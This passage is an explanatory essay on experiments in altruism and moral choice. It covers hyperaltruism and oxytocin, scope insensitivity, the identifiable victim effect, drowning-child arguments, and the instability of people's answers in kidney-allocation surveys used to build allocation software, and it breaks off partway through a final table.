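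Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, tested whether hyperaltruism survives when the person choosing is trying to avoid losing money. Eighty students at Peking University each made 240 choices. In the gain version, a student might choose between gaining ¥15 with 10 shocks and gaining ¥10 with 5 shocks. In the loss version, the choice was between losing ¥10 with 10 shocks and losing ¥15 with 5 shocks. In both versions, the student could be ¥5 better off if someone received five more shocks. Students started with ¥40, which covered any losses.

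In the gain version, students chose the less painful option more often for the stranger than for themselves, but in the loss version the difference was close to zero. The table gives the size of this difference as η² (eta squared), roughly the share of the variation that the difference explains, leaving aside variation due to other factors. The table also includes a second study, described below.

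| Group | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 80 students | 0.175 | 0.008 |
| Second study, placebo, 46 men | 0.172 | less than 0.001 |
| Second study, oxytocin, the same 46 men | 0.360 | 0.352 |

The difference between gains and losses was large in the first study (η² = 0.295, p < 0.001) and appeared again in the placebo session of the second. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain, doesn't explain it. If losing ¥1 feels as bad as missing out on ¥2, a student should halve both her price for a shock to herself and her price for a shock to the stranger, which would leave the ratio between them the same. Zhang and colleagues also found that students' response to shocks to the stranger, relative to shocks to themselves, differed between gains and losses, while their relative response to money didn't change significantly.

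### What oxytocin changed

In the second study, each of the 46 men did the task twice, 5–7 days apart, after using a nasal spray that contained either oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, or a placebo. Oxytocin brought back the difference between self and stranger in the loss version. The interaction that tests this was significant (p = 0.016), and its F statistic implies an η² of about 0.12. (The article prints 0.483, which is the correct value for a different effect.)

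The men also rated whether the task was about helping the other person or harming them, from −4 (helping) to 4 (harming). After the placebo, they saw it more as harming when they stood to gain money than when they stood to lose it (p = 0.028). Oxytocin made them see the task more as harming when they stood to lose money (p = 0.046), and the difference disappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people are hyperaltruistic when they think of themselves as harming someone for their own benefit. This is plausible, but the men gave their ratings after making their choices, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

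Overall, oxytocin made the men choose the more painful option more often (η² = 0.483), so we also can't conclude that it made them kinder. The ratio of prices, w, can rise because someone demands more money to hurt a stranger or because she demands less to be hurt herself. If she demands 40p to shock either the stranger or herself, w is 1. If she then becomes willing to take a shock herself for 20p, w rises to 2, but the stranger is no better off. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that oxytocin can increase pain tolerance, but they doubt that this explains an effect that depends on whether money is gained or lost.

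In an earlier study, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett and others found that the antidepressant citalopram made people more averse to harming both themselves and others, but did not change the difference between the two aversions.

The second study was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan in advance, but the planned sample was only 60 men. Everyone in both studies was a student, and only men received oxytocin. There were also no real receivers, because the researchers told both members of each pair that they were the decider. Any student who suspected this had less reason to spare the stranger, but that suspicion would apply to gains as well as losses, so it doesn't easily explain why the two versions differed.

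### Imagined shocks and real ones

People might also be more generous when the money and the pain are imaginary. *What we say and what we do* predicts that a chance of personal gain will outweigh the rule against harming others more often when the gain is real.

Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, ran a hypothetical version of Crockett's task online. They told participants to imagine shocks about as painful as an injection at the doctor's. In a sample of 113 people, participants chose fewer shocks and less money 46% of the time when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% of the time when the shocks were for themselves. In a second sample of 212 people, the figures were 42% and 37%. That difference was also significant, but the difference between the two values of κ was not (p = 0.10).

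The average values of κ imply a w of about 1.4 in the first sample and 1.2 in the second, compared with 1.7 to 2 for real shocks. So there is no sign that imaginary stakes exaggerate hyperaltruism. But the comparison is rough, because the online participants were Americans imagining a different pain, and a ratio calculated from averages doesn't give the typical person's weight.

The same people also did a task with real money. They could tick boxes on a screen to earn extra credits, either for themselves or for a stranger, or rest and earn the minimum of one credit. The model subtracts λE² from the reward, where E is the effort and λ is how much the person minds it. The average λ was 0.02 when people worked for themselves and about 0.1 when they worked for a stranger. If ticking boxes is equally tedious in both cases, they gave a stranger's real earnings about a fifth of the weight of their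 own, even though they gave a stranger's imagined pain more weight than their own.

Still, people who were more hyperaltruistic about shocks were also more willing to work for a stranger (a correlation of 0.33 across the 325 participants). Volz and colleagues found no link between refusing to hurt a stranger for money and accepting pain oneself so that a stranger could profit. The results may differ because the tasks did, or by chance, since a study of 63 people would miss a correlation of 0.33 about a quarter of the time.

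### Whether responsibility justifies the difference

A person who shocks a stranger for money is responsible for the stranger's pain, but if she declines to be shocked for the stranger's profit, she has only failed to do him a favour. Volz and colleagues note that moral philosophers distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them, and that some think accepting physical harm to benefit someone else is praiseworthy but not required. A person could easily stand by both of her choices on these grounds.

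Her weight for the stranger's welfare might then be steady, with a separate reluctance to be the one who hurts him. Suppose she would pay a to avoid a shock to herself and wa + g to avoid giving one to the stranger, where w is her weight for his welfare and g is the extra amount she would pay to avoid being responsible. Crockett's average prices give 20w + g = 40 and 30w + g = 50, so w = 1 and g = 20p. On this reading, people cared about the stranger's pain exactly as much as their own and would pay another 20p to avoid causing it. But two rounded averages are a weak basis for such a precise answer, and a lower w with a larger g would fit almost as well.

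The charge can also explain the results in Volz's experiment. Suppose w = 0.5 and a shock is as bad for its recipient as losing $1. If the charge for profiting from the stranger's pain is $1, the decider demands $1.50 to have the stranger shocked. She demands $2 to be shocked herself when the stranger gets the money. When the stranger gets both the shock and the money, a smaller charge of 25 cents would make her demand $1.50 again. These amounts match the observed order, but with two adjustable charges, some combination was likely to match it.

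A person whose concern for a stranger's pain depends on who is responsible for it is no more inconsistent than a mother who favors her own child. An impartial moralist could still object that the shock hurts the stranger equally whoever is responsible.

The Beijing students' choices are harder to defend. They were just as responsible for the stranger's shocks when they were avoiding a loss as when they were making a gain, but their extra reluctance to hurt him disappeared when they were avoiding a loss. Avoiding a loss may be a better excuse than seeking a gain, as when someone steals to keep her home rather than to buy a second one, but these students stood to lose at most ¥40, which the experimenters had just given them. Each student made both kinds of choice with the money and the number of shocks on the screen, so neither hidden consequences nor differences between people can explain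 the change. Nobody then showed the students their two sets of choices side by side and asked whether they stood by both.

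## One identified child and thousands of unseen ones

In nearly all the experiments so far, one person decided what would happen to one other, but most appeals for help are about many people. Suppose a benefit is worth b to each of N strangers, and a woman gives each of them the same weight w. The total benefit is then worth wbN to her, so doubling N should double what she would pay for it. Psychologists call it *scope insensitivity* when concern, or willingness to pay, barely grows with the number of victims.

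### Birds, wilderness and drinking water

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, describes the standard example in his essay *Scope Insensitivity*. William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and told each group a different number of birds to be saved.

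| Birds saved | Answer | Price per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

Two other surveys in the essay found some response to numbers, though a weak one. In four western US states, people valued the protection of all 57 local wilderness areas only 28% more highly than the protection of a single one. When researchers multiplied the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by about 600, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, or roughly fourfold. (If the respondents were thinking of their own tap water, their answers partly measure concern for themselves.)

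Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe such patterns with the formula

R = X·N^b,

where X is the response to one victim, N is the number of victims and R is the response to all of them. (This b is an exponent, not the benefit above.) If every life counts equally, b is 1. If b is between 0 and 1, each additional victim adds less than the one before, much as a second candle brightens a room less than the first. The surveys imply a b of about 0.02 for the birds, 0.06 for the wilderness areas and 0.22 for the drinking water. Even at 0.22, N has to rise more than twentyfold before the response doubles.

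The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007, republished online in 2023), calls this psychophysical numbing and thinks it helps explain why governments and the public ignore genocide. It can't be the whole explanation, because the total response would still grow with the number of victims, even if slowly. He therefore suggests that compassion can also collapse, so that the total response shrinks as the number rises. A hundred victims get ten times the response that one victim gets if b = 0.5, but only a tenth of it if b = −0.5.

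People also respond to the proportion of victims saved. In one study that Slovic describes, participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were, which implies paying at most about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second. In another study, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people than to one that would save 150 people.

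### Separate questions and side-by-side choices

Nobody in the bird survey had to pay, and each person heard only one number. Someone who hears about 20,000 birds may have no idea whether that is a lot, so she may name whatever seems a decent donation to wildlife. If someone in another group names the same sum for 200,000 birds, neither has contradicted herself. Since the groups were presumably similar, we can infer that most people would have given much the same answer to a different number, but not that they would defend both answers.

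A reader's comment on *Scope Insensitivity* gives a more sympathetic explanation. If saving ten swans is worth $100 to the commenter, saving 100,000 should be worth $1 million, which the commenter doesn't have. For large problems, the commenter therefore asks what each person would have to pay if a reasonable share of the population contributed. A limited budget might explain payments that stop growing at $10,000, but not at $80. Paying a fair share explains the $80 better, at least if respondents were thinking of a fixed job such as covering the ponds, which would cost about the same however many birds landed there.

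People sometimes respond to the number of people in need when they can compare the options. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked participants to contribute to a treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The treatment cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Participants who saw only one appeal gave far more for a single child than for the group. But Slovic reports that when others had to choose between one of the children and the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven.

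Dickert and colleagues found less consistency in a small study in Vienna. They showed 41 people graphs of three rules for distributing food aid and asked which they preferred. Judging by the reported test statistic, 31 chose the rule that gives each additional person in need equal weight, and ten chose the rule that gives each additional person less weight. The same people then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247. About two-thirds chose the first, which saves fewer lives, so many of them must have broken the rule they had just endorsed. But the difference was only three lives, and someone might reasonably care about keeping a community nearly whole.

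A technique called unit asking gets people to think about the number of children in need before they decide how much to give. The researcher first asks people what they would give to help one child, and then what they would give to help the whole group. Once they have named a sum for one child, offering the same sum for twenty looks odd to them. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that the technique significantly increased willingness to donate in four studies.

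### A girl called Rokia

Charities usually ask for donations by showing one person in need rather than citing statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting three million children in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave, on average, more than twice as much as those who read the statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

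The researchers also tried to correct people's tendency to react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the first study, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson explaining this tendency. In the third, some participants saw Rokia's story together with the statistics. In the fourth, participants first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings.

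| Study and condition | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First study, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First study, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third study, one type of appeal | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Third study, both together | $1.43 | |
| Fourth study, after describing feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth study, after arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Each intervention reduced the gifts to Rokia, and none noticeably increased the gifts to the others. Small and colleagues ran a second study, in which everyone read the lesson, to check whether its wording had hinted that people give too much to individuals. Donations didn't depend on whether the lesson mentioned giving more to individuals or less to statistical victims. They conclude that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for a particular child but doesn't create sympathy for statistical victims.

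The two letters differed in more than identifiability. Gifts to Rokia were for her, while the other gifts went to general relief, so donors might have preferred to know what their money would do. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein avoids this problem. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and told some people that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose one later. Nobody learned which family, but people gave more when the charity had already chosen.

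Later evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help that people offered. If gifts vary about as much as they did in the first Rokia study, with a standard deviation of roughly $2, this correlation amounts to a difference of about 20 cents, compared with $1.66 in that study.

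Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the pooled studies and found signs that positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, which corresponds to a difference of less than one cent. They also ran their own version of Small and colleagues' experiment and found no support for the effect. The top of their 95% interval corresponds to a difference of about 22 cents.

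The effect might still exist under special conditions. According to *The identifiable victim effect*, it is reliable mainly when there is a single victim, or when the appeal asks for money, shows a photograph of a child in poverty, or concerns someone who is hardly to blame. But the appeal for Rokia meets all of these conditions, so an experiment modelled on it should have found the effect if any experiment would.

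Other studies have also failed to find the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two studies, each with about 1,000 people, that found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. When researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans, who imagined having $5 to give, the amounts offered did not depend on the number of children or whether they were identified. In the unit-asking studies, pictures and personal details made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more, and in one study they were willing to give less.

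Some evidence points the other way. *Compassion Fade* reports that both feelings and donations were greatest for a single child. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that people were less inclined to help larger groups of victims, but selective publication may have inflated that result too.

A named child with a photograph therefore does not reliably attract more money than statistics do. The average difference is probably between nothing and 20 cents out of $5.

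Scope insensitivity has held up better. In the experiment with sick children, the same sum would save either one child or all eight. People who offer equal amounts in both cases are giving each of the eight only an eighth of the weight. (Equal gifts to Rokia and to general famine relief are different, because five dollars buys about as much food either way.)

### Ponds and envelopes

Someone who notices that she cares too little about the many, relative to the one, could try to care more about the many or less about the one. Philosophers have mostly argued for caring more about the many. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes, but that is trivial compared with the child's death. He argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable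 moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle makes no exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help, so it applies equally to famine relief.

Someone can save the child in the pond and decline to donate without being inconsistent. If she values her own life at $14.2 million, ruining $200 worth of clothes to save the child implies that w is at least 0.000014, and declining to spend $5,500 on malaria nets implies that w is at most 0.00039. Both can be true. The choices conflict only if she would also give up more than $5,500 at the pond, for example by ruining an expensive watch that she has no time to take off. Most people would presumably say that she should ruin the watch.

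Peter Unger describes a more expensive rescue in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). A driver refuses to take an injured man to hospital because the blood would do about $5,000 of damage to the seats of his vintage car, and the man loses a leg. In another case, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, and about thirty more children die. People tend to condemn the driver and excuse the person who threw away the letter, although the second refusal saved less money and did more harm. Unger argues that our thinking is distorted because the children's need is not conspicuous and because the thought of all those who will die anyway makes helping a few seem futile.

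His prices are out of date. At GiveWell's current figures, saving a life costs between $3,500 and $5,500, so $100 covers about 2 to 3 percent of the cost. But the comparison still holds, because saving a life for $5,500 is a much better use of money than saving a leg for $5,000.

Frances Kamm objects that pairs like these differ in many ways at once. To isolate distance, she imagines a visitor to a foreign country who is the only person able to save a drowning child, by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. In one version the pond is next to the visitor, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the duty to help is stronger when the pond is near. She also argues that a factor can matter in one context and not in another, so one pair of cases in which distance seems irrelevant can't prove that it never matters.

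If Kamm is right, someone can give a nearby child more weight without being inconsistent, but her cases don't show how much more. If a person would give up $5,500 to save a child at the pond but wouldn't pay $550 to save a child abroad, distance would have to justify giving the nearby child at least ten times as much weight.

The essayist Scott Alexander has recently tested whether distance matters morally with more unusual cases, in which people can rescue children through portals or with remote-controlled robots. In these cases, being thousands of miles away seems a poor excuse for not helping. One could reply that a robot's operator is close in the way that matters, since she can see the child and act at once, while a donor can't do either.

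Alexander also imagines a river that carries all the drowning children of a vast city past one spot. Travis Timmerman made a related argument in 2015 about a woman who passes hundreds of ponds every day, each with a drowning child in it. He thinks it is permissible for her, at least once in her life, to let a child drown so that she can do something for herself. If so, people may accept a strict duty at Singer's pond partly because they assume they will face such an emergency only once. As with donations, though, this is a reason to stop helping at some point, not to refuse the first time.

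Another difference is that many other people could also help the unseen children. If four million children die each year and saving each one costs $5,500, saving them all would cost $22 billion, or $22 each from a billion better-off people. The real cost would be higher, because saving each child would become more expensive as the cheapest opportunities ran out. Liam Murphy has defended the view that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their share. This view is attractive for taxes but much less so for rescues. If two adults find two children drowning and one adult walks away, few people would say that the other may leave after saving one child.

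### Multiplying and dividing

Singer and Unger treat the response to the nearby victim as the standard. Yudkowsky does the same with arithmetic, under the slogan "shut up and multiply". In his approach, you multiply your concern for one person by the number of people affected and act on the result, even if you can't feel that much concern.

In 2010, the computer engineer Wei Dai described doing the reverse. He had wondered why he was so uninterested in the case of Amanda Knox, an American on trial for murder in Italy, when other people were outraged by what looked like an injustice. He explained that he had noticed how limited his concern for humanity was, and had decided that it was crazy to care much about random individuals. In effect, he had divided his limited concern among everyone. Both methods seem to have changed how the two men felt, and Dai saw no obvious way to choose between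 them.

Suppose a woman would pay $5,000 to save one child in front of her, and $50,000 to press a button that would save all four million young children who would otherwise die this year. If the children count equally, these two amounts conflict. The table shows three ways to remove the conflict, with w calculated by valuing her own life at $14.2 million.

| Method | Value of one child | Value of four million | w |
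|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | $5,000 | $20 billion | 0.00035 |
| Compromise | $7.91 | $31.6 million | 0.00000056 |
| Divide | 1.25 cents | $50,000 | 0.0000000009 |

The compromise changes both answers by the same factor, about 632. All three methods are consistent, as is any other value for one child, provided that four million children are worth four million times as much. Consistency therefore fixes the ratio between the two values but not the values themselves. If she multiplies her answer for one child, she should save every child she can at $5,000 each until she is much poorer, whereas if she divides her answer for four million, she shouldn't even get her shoes wet to save the child in front of her.

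She could also reject the equation and let each additional child count for less. With b = 0.5, a letter about ten children would matter to her about 3.2 times as much as a letter about one. Ten letters about one child each would together matter ten times as much, even if they were about the same ten children. Her concern would then depend on how the charity divided the children among its letters, which she would hardly want to defend.

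To avoid this, she could count every child that anyone saves. But after four million, the next child would count for only 1/4,000 as much as the first, which is close to dividing. Or she could count only the children she has saved herself. That is consistent and fits the feeling of having done one's part. It also gives full weight to the first child she saves, wherever that child lives.

Since consistency can't settle the matter, anyone who prefers multiplying concern by the number of victims needs another reason. Yudkowsky's is that feelings are unreliable when numbers are large. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the missing concern reflects a limit of imagination, not a judgement about the birds. And nobody thinks a child's death is less bad for that child because others are dying too.

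This is a good reason to treat the millionth child like the first, but it doesn't determine how much either should count. A person can understand exactly how bad death is for a child and still give it little weight against her own interests. Vivid feelings can also mislead. Slovic mentions that people had already spent $48,000 trying to rescue a dog stranded on a drifting tanker, and that a newspaper photograph of a calf led the British government to change its policy on slaughtering cattle.

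A better objection to dividing is that it can confuse how much people can pay with how much they care. The woman may have offered $50,000 for the button because that was all she had. Dividing a year's donations by the number of children in need is a worse mistake. If she gives $500, her money would save only about a tenth of one child, so she isn't valuing four million children at $500. But this objection doesn't explain the bird survey, since many people who offered about $80 could presumably have paid more.

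Or she could keep whichever judgement she is surer of. Hardly anyone accepts that you may let a child drown to save your shoes. Few people accept that you must give away most of what you own, but they are probably less certain in rejecting that. This favours multiplying, unless people are certain about the pond because the scene is vivid, as someone who divides will say they are.

Pointing out that multiplying saves more lives doesn't help, because how much those lives should count with her is exactly what is in dispute.

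One could instead let people reflect and see what they do. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias can't be that people give too much to one victim or too little to the rest. After the lesson, their participants gave Rokia $1.47 less and the others only 9 cents more, which is roughly the result dividing would give. Kogut and Ritov's participants also gave less on average when they considered one child and a group together. Unit asking has the opposite effect: people who first name a sum for one child then offer more for the group. The lesson's effect may not be reliable, given the failed replication. But if it and the unit-asking effect are both real, whether people multiply or divide depends partly on whether a researcher begins with the one child or with the comparison.

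## Choosing who gets a kidney

In most of the choices so far, people weighed their own money, time or safety against someone else's interests, and the situation usually changed between choices. Someone deciding which of two strangers should get a kidney gives up nothing herself, and a researcher can ask her the same question again a week later. If her answer changes, neither self-interest nor a new set of options can explain it. Her choices show how much one stranger counts with her relative to another, but they don't show w, because none of her own interests are at stake.

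### Why researchers collect these choices

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). There are far too few organs for all of them, so any allocation system needs priorities. Researchers ask people to choose between patients to build software that sets those priorities as doctors, patients or the public would.

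In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's preferences to set priorities in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm chooses the swaps, using weights that a committee often sets ad hoc. The researchers instead based the weights on a survey of 289 people online, who chose between fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs. The algorithm then used the resulting weights to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. In simulations, it matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. The researchers present this as a proof of concept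 and don't recommend their weights for real patients.

The official US transplant network, OPTN (2022), planned a similar exercise in which members of the public would compare goals such as medical urgency two at a time. Their answers would help decide how much each goal should count in a new kidney policy. Larkin (2022) reported the results that April in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*. Surveys like these usually question each person only once, so they can't show whether people would give the same answers again.

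### From choices to weights

The usual way to turn such choices into weights is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each patient a score, which is the sum of his features multiplied by their weights, and assumes that the patient with the higher score is more likely to get the kidney. In symbols,

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …,

where P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight she gives that feature. The left side is the log odds of choosing A. It is 0 when she is equally likely to choose either patient, and positive when she favours A.

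Suppose only two features matter to her, and her weights are 0.2 for each year of life gained and 1.6 for each dependent. One dependent then counts for as much as eight years of life. If A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while B would gain 10 years and has one, the log odds of her choosing A are 0.2 × 10 − 1.6 = 0.4, so she chooses A 60% of the time. If instead A has two dependents and B has none, the log odds are 5.2 and she chooses A more than 99% of the time.

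Doubling both weights would raise the 60% to 69%, but a dependent would still be worth eight years of life. The ratio between the weights describes her values, and their size describes how reliably she acts on them. She can therefore give different answers to the same question even if her values don't change.

### Two weeks of the same questions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient was on the left to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, all of whom had answered at least half of the questions.

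A person's *response instability* on a repeated pair is the share of her answers that differ from the one she gave more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, and the maximum is 50%. The table groups the repeated pairs by how much participants agreed with one another.

| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average instability |
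|---|---|---|
| Six uncontroversial pairs | 99% or more | About 1% or less |
| First study, two mildly controversial pairs | 92% | 5% and 6% |
| First study, controversial pair | 59% | 10% |
| Second study, controversial pair 1 | 63% | 14% |
| Second study, controversial pair 2 | 53% | 14% |
| Second study, controversial pair 3 | 72% | 12% |

Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial pairs as 10–18%, although the averages for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. If someone with 14% instability chooses A 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

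Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). The number of features to compare doesn't explain much either, since one pair that differed in five features had an instability of only 1%.

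Close calls are a better explanation. The researchers estimated each person's weights and found that people changed their answers more often when their scores for the two patients were close. The person in the example above would show the same pattern, with an instability of 40% on the close pair and less than 1% on the clear one, even though her weights never changed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that she may be indifferent between two patients with similar scores. In that case she isn't contradicting herself, though her choice still matters to the patients.

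### A larger study

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and more features. Participants did up to five sessions, on average about two days apart, and the results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session again had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session.

The patients could now differ in eight ways: dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, drinking, past violent crimes, weight, expected working hours, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. In one repeated pair, patient A was obese, had no dependents or criminal record, and didn't drink. Patient B was a healthy weight, had three dependents and two convictions, and drank one drink a day. The other four features were equal.

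Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest for the two pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who flipped a coin every time would average about 34% over six answers, rather than 50%, because chance alone usually gives one patient a majority. On the hardest pairs, people's instability was therefore more than half what coin flipping would produce.

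Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability isn't just random noise, because it was higher when people found a pair difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because random slips also change more answers when two patients have similar scores, as the two-feature example shows.

### Unstable answers and unstable models

To find out whether people's underlying weights changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then used two models of the same person to predict that person's choices in 10,000 random pairs. *Model instability* is how much these predictions differ, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

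The two kinds of instability can occur separately. A person who is torn between two patients may keep changing her answer even though her weights stay the same. Another person may come to care less about patients' drinking and more about their waiting time, yet give the same answers to all six repeated pairs because those pairs are easy for her.

Models fitted to the same person can also differ when she hasn't changed, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine her weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models from two sessions of the same simulated person agreed on about 88% of pairs. For real people the figure was about 80%, only slightly higher than the 73–75% for models of two different people.

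The gap between 80% and 88%, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed how they decided, could come at least partly from random errors. The simulated people made none, but a real person with steady weights sometimes would, and her errors would make the fitted models agree less. The larger study gives better evidence of change, because two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random errors wouldn't become more frequent with more days between sessions, so some people's weights probably did drift. The correlation was only −0.12, however, so the drift was modest over the week or so that the study lasted.

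### Simplifying and wavering

Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on each kind of stability. (About half of them therefore count as unstable by definition.)

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, then on fewer still |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified |
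| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

The evidence of simplification comes from entropy, defined as −Σ sₖ ln sₖ, where sₖ is feature k's share of the total influence on a person's choices. Entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight matter equally. In the two groups with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session, and the most important feature gained influence.

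People may simplify because practice helps them work out what they care about, or because they are tired of comparing patients. Participants who finished all five sessions said how much each feature had influenced them, and those with stable answers named more features than their choices reflected. This supports the tiredness explanation a little better, since someone who had decided that only waiting time mattered would presumably say so. But people are often wrong about what influences them, and a model fitted to 60 answers can miss a small influence.

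The 153 people in the last group may have answered more randomly. They decided faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, which suggests less thought. Another possibility is that they judged each case on its own merits without trying to follow a rule. We can't use their fitted weights to distinguish these explanations, because random answers would also produce a model that seems to use many features and keeps changing.

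These differences affect how well software can predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, but the gap between the groups was smaller, at 5 points.

For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse with time. The researchers' fitted equation for models trained on the first session implies an error rate of about 27% ten questions later and 31% after 240 questions. Since the most stable group's error rate was only about 15% at the start, most of the gap existed before any drift could build up. Wavering therefore seems to have caused more prediction errors than changes of mind did, at least over so short a period.

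### Sacrificing one to save five

People's answers to other moral dilemmas change similarly. Boerstler and colleagues compare their results with those of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who used sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save five others. In that study, 288 people rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of them switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they shouldn't, with an average of 14%.

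This figure is the chance that two answers differ, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% for the hardest kidney pairs in the second study, although the two look the same. For those pairs, the chance that two answers differ would be between 14% and about 25%. So the dilemmas probably produced less switching than the most controversial kidney choices, even though the dilemmas were designed to be hard. The scale also had a neutral midpoint that undecided people could choose.

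Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason. They brought 241 of the participants back for a third session, since a considered change should last. But people who had switched sides between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again. About 16% said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. Some considered changes may have gone unreported, because people don't always know why they change an answer, but most of the switching looks like wavering.

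### Which answer a system should follow

A woman choosing which of two patients should get a kidney might pick A on Monday and B on Friday. Keswani and colleagues ask whether software meant to decide as she would should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. They think it depends on why she changed. If she had never thought about the question before Monday and has since worked out what matters to her, there is more reason to follow her later answer. The earlier answer is the better guide if by Friday she was tired and looked only at the number of dependents. If she has no preference, the software could use waiting time or a lottery instead.

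Her choices alone don't show which of these is true. One remedy is to show her both answers and ask for her reasons, and Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that comparing patients confuses means with ends, so they instead ask people to compare the results of whole policies, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after transplants. This may be a better question, but the answers could also be unstable, and Zilberstein and colleagues expect noise when two outcomes are almost equally good.

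A simpler reply is that averaging repeated answers removes the noise, which is true if a person has a settled view and her slips are independent. If she chooses A 86% of the time, a majority of five answers will favor A about 98% of the time. If she chooses A only 60% of the time, the figure rises to just 68%, though a mistake about such a weak preference also matters less to her.

Averaging a person's judgments fails when her view has changed. The table shows three imaginary people who each judge the same pair of patients ten times a week for two weeks.

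| Person | Chose A, first week | Chose A, second week | Overall share for A | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A, with a few slips | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 15% |
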